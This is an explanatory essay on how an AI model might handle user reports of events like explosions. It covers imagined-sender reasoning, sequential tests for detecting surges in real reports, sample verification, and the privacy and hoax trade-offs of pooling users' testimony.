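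Suppose one user writes, "I just felt an explosion, what should I do?" Claude might imagine 1,000 people sending this message at different times and places. If the probability of a real explosion is 1%, about ten of them are in danger, and most of the others heard a truck or a firework. A good answer helps the ten without frightening the other 990, which is another reason to give conditional safety advice.

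Imagining 1,000 senders provides no evidence of an explosion, so its probability, p, stays at 1%. The thought experiment only helps estimate the downsides of each response for the decision rule. If 1,000 people in one city really sent the message within three minutes, p would change enormously.

The exercise also leads Claude to give the same answer to everyone who sends the same words in the same context. If Claude counted actual reports instead, the fortieth person would get a different answer from the first. An assistant that confused the exercise with counting could become more confident that an explosion had happened because it had imagined many people reporting it.

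### Monitoring a stream of reports

To count real messages, a provider has to look at them together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* compares two US databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond, but doesn't analyze the complaints itself. VAERS staff do analyze their reports together. An assistant that replies separately to forty people is like the complaint database, because each person gets an answer but nobody notices how many people wrote in.

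A provider that checks for a surge every minute will get many false alarms by chance. Sequential tests limit these false alarms however often the provider checks. The 2025 paper uses one such method as its running example. Dai and others developed it for reports of harm from a bank's lending software or a vaccine. As reports come in, it tests whether one group of people is overrepresented among them.

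A sequential test for the explosion can work like a series of bets that explosion reports from the city have risen to ten times their usual rate. Every minute, the provider adds an imaginary dollar to a pot that holds all earlier winnings. It then multiplies the pot by how many times more likely that minute's number of reports is at the raised rate than at the usual one. If the city normally sends one report every twelve minutes, a minute without reports multiplies the pot by about 0.47. Each report multiplies it by a further ten, so a minute with three reports multiplies it by about 472.

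If nothing has changed, these bets are fair, so on average the pot contains only what the provider has staked. The provider sounds an alarm when the pot reaches A dollars, so by the time of a false alarm it must have staked at least A dollars on average. Staking A dollars takes A minutes, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least A minutes.

If A were set to 525,600, the number of minutes in a year, false alarms from this city would be at least a year apart on average. Seven reports within three minutes would still set off the alarm, and the forty reports would do so within the first minute. The same seven reports would be enough even if A were 1.44 million, which would limit a provider monitoring 1,000 topics to about one false alarm a day.

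The guarantee holds only if the provider knows the usual rate and people report independently. A popular post, an emergency drill or New Year's Eve breaks one or both conditions. The alarm would then show only that reports had surged, not that there had been an explosion. VAERS staff investigate further when reports surge, and an assistant could do the same by searching.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting* also suggests verifying a sample of the reports to find out how people are reporting. A provider could pick ten of the forty senders at random and ask whether they felt the blast or read about it. If half of the forty had felt it, the chance that all ten had only read about it would be about 1 in 4,600. So if all ten honestly answered that they had only read about it, that would be strong evidence that most of the messages were secondhand.

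### Should providers pool testimony at all?

The best argument against pooling reports is that it would create permanent risks for a few minutes' advantage. Where emergency services work well, dispatchers already have the calls and know roughly where they came from, and police or seismologists often publish something within minutes. An assistant that waits for them loses little and avoids repeating a hoax to a whole city. Once people know that forty messages can change the assistant's answers, pranksters and governments have a reason to send them.

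Privacy may be an even stronger objection. Someone who asks an assistant about a bang has not agreed to be a witness, and a message about police firing on a crowd reveals that its sender was probably there. A government could also demand access to a system that maps such messages minute by minute and use it for surveillance. OpenAI tells its models to treat users' private content as confidential by default and not to share it without permission, even in paraphrase. A count of forty reports reveals much less than a paraphrase, but a count from a village with three users could reveal almost as much.

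Supporters of pooling can reply that these arguments assume a competent and honest official source. Many places have few seismometers, slow emergency services or no free press. In 2010, people in Iloca and Duao reported a tsunami that Chile's government did not at first acknowledge. In December 2019, the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues about patients with an illness he took for SARS, and police reprimanded him for spreading false statements. He was wrong about the virus, but there was an outbreak of a dangerous new disease, and an assistant that trusted only official sources would have treated his warning as false.

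Under the decision rule, both sides can be right. If officials will confirm an explosion within five minutes, a miss delays the news by only five minutes, so the threshold for asserting it should be high. A miss is much worse if officials will never confirm the explosion. If a miss is then as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops from 95% to 50%.

Supporters also point to the harm that CJR saw in confident denials of true reports. This is a good argument against denial but a weaker one for pooling, because an assistant can stop denying an explosion after one user's message, without looking at anyone else's. Pooling also lets the assistant tell a worried person that others nearby noticed the same thing, and start a search before any single message seems to justify one.

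A provider could get some of this benefit with users' consent. The assistant could ask a person who felt shaking whether to send a report to the USGS, so users would know what they were sharing and with whom. This would work well for an earthquake in California, but it would not help people whose government denies the event. They have the most to gain from pooled reports, but they also face the greatest danger if the authorities find out who sent them. Their government can also easily create thousands of false accounts.
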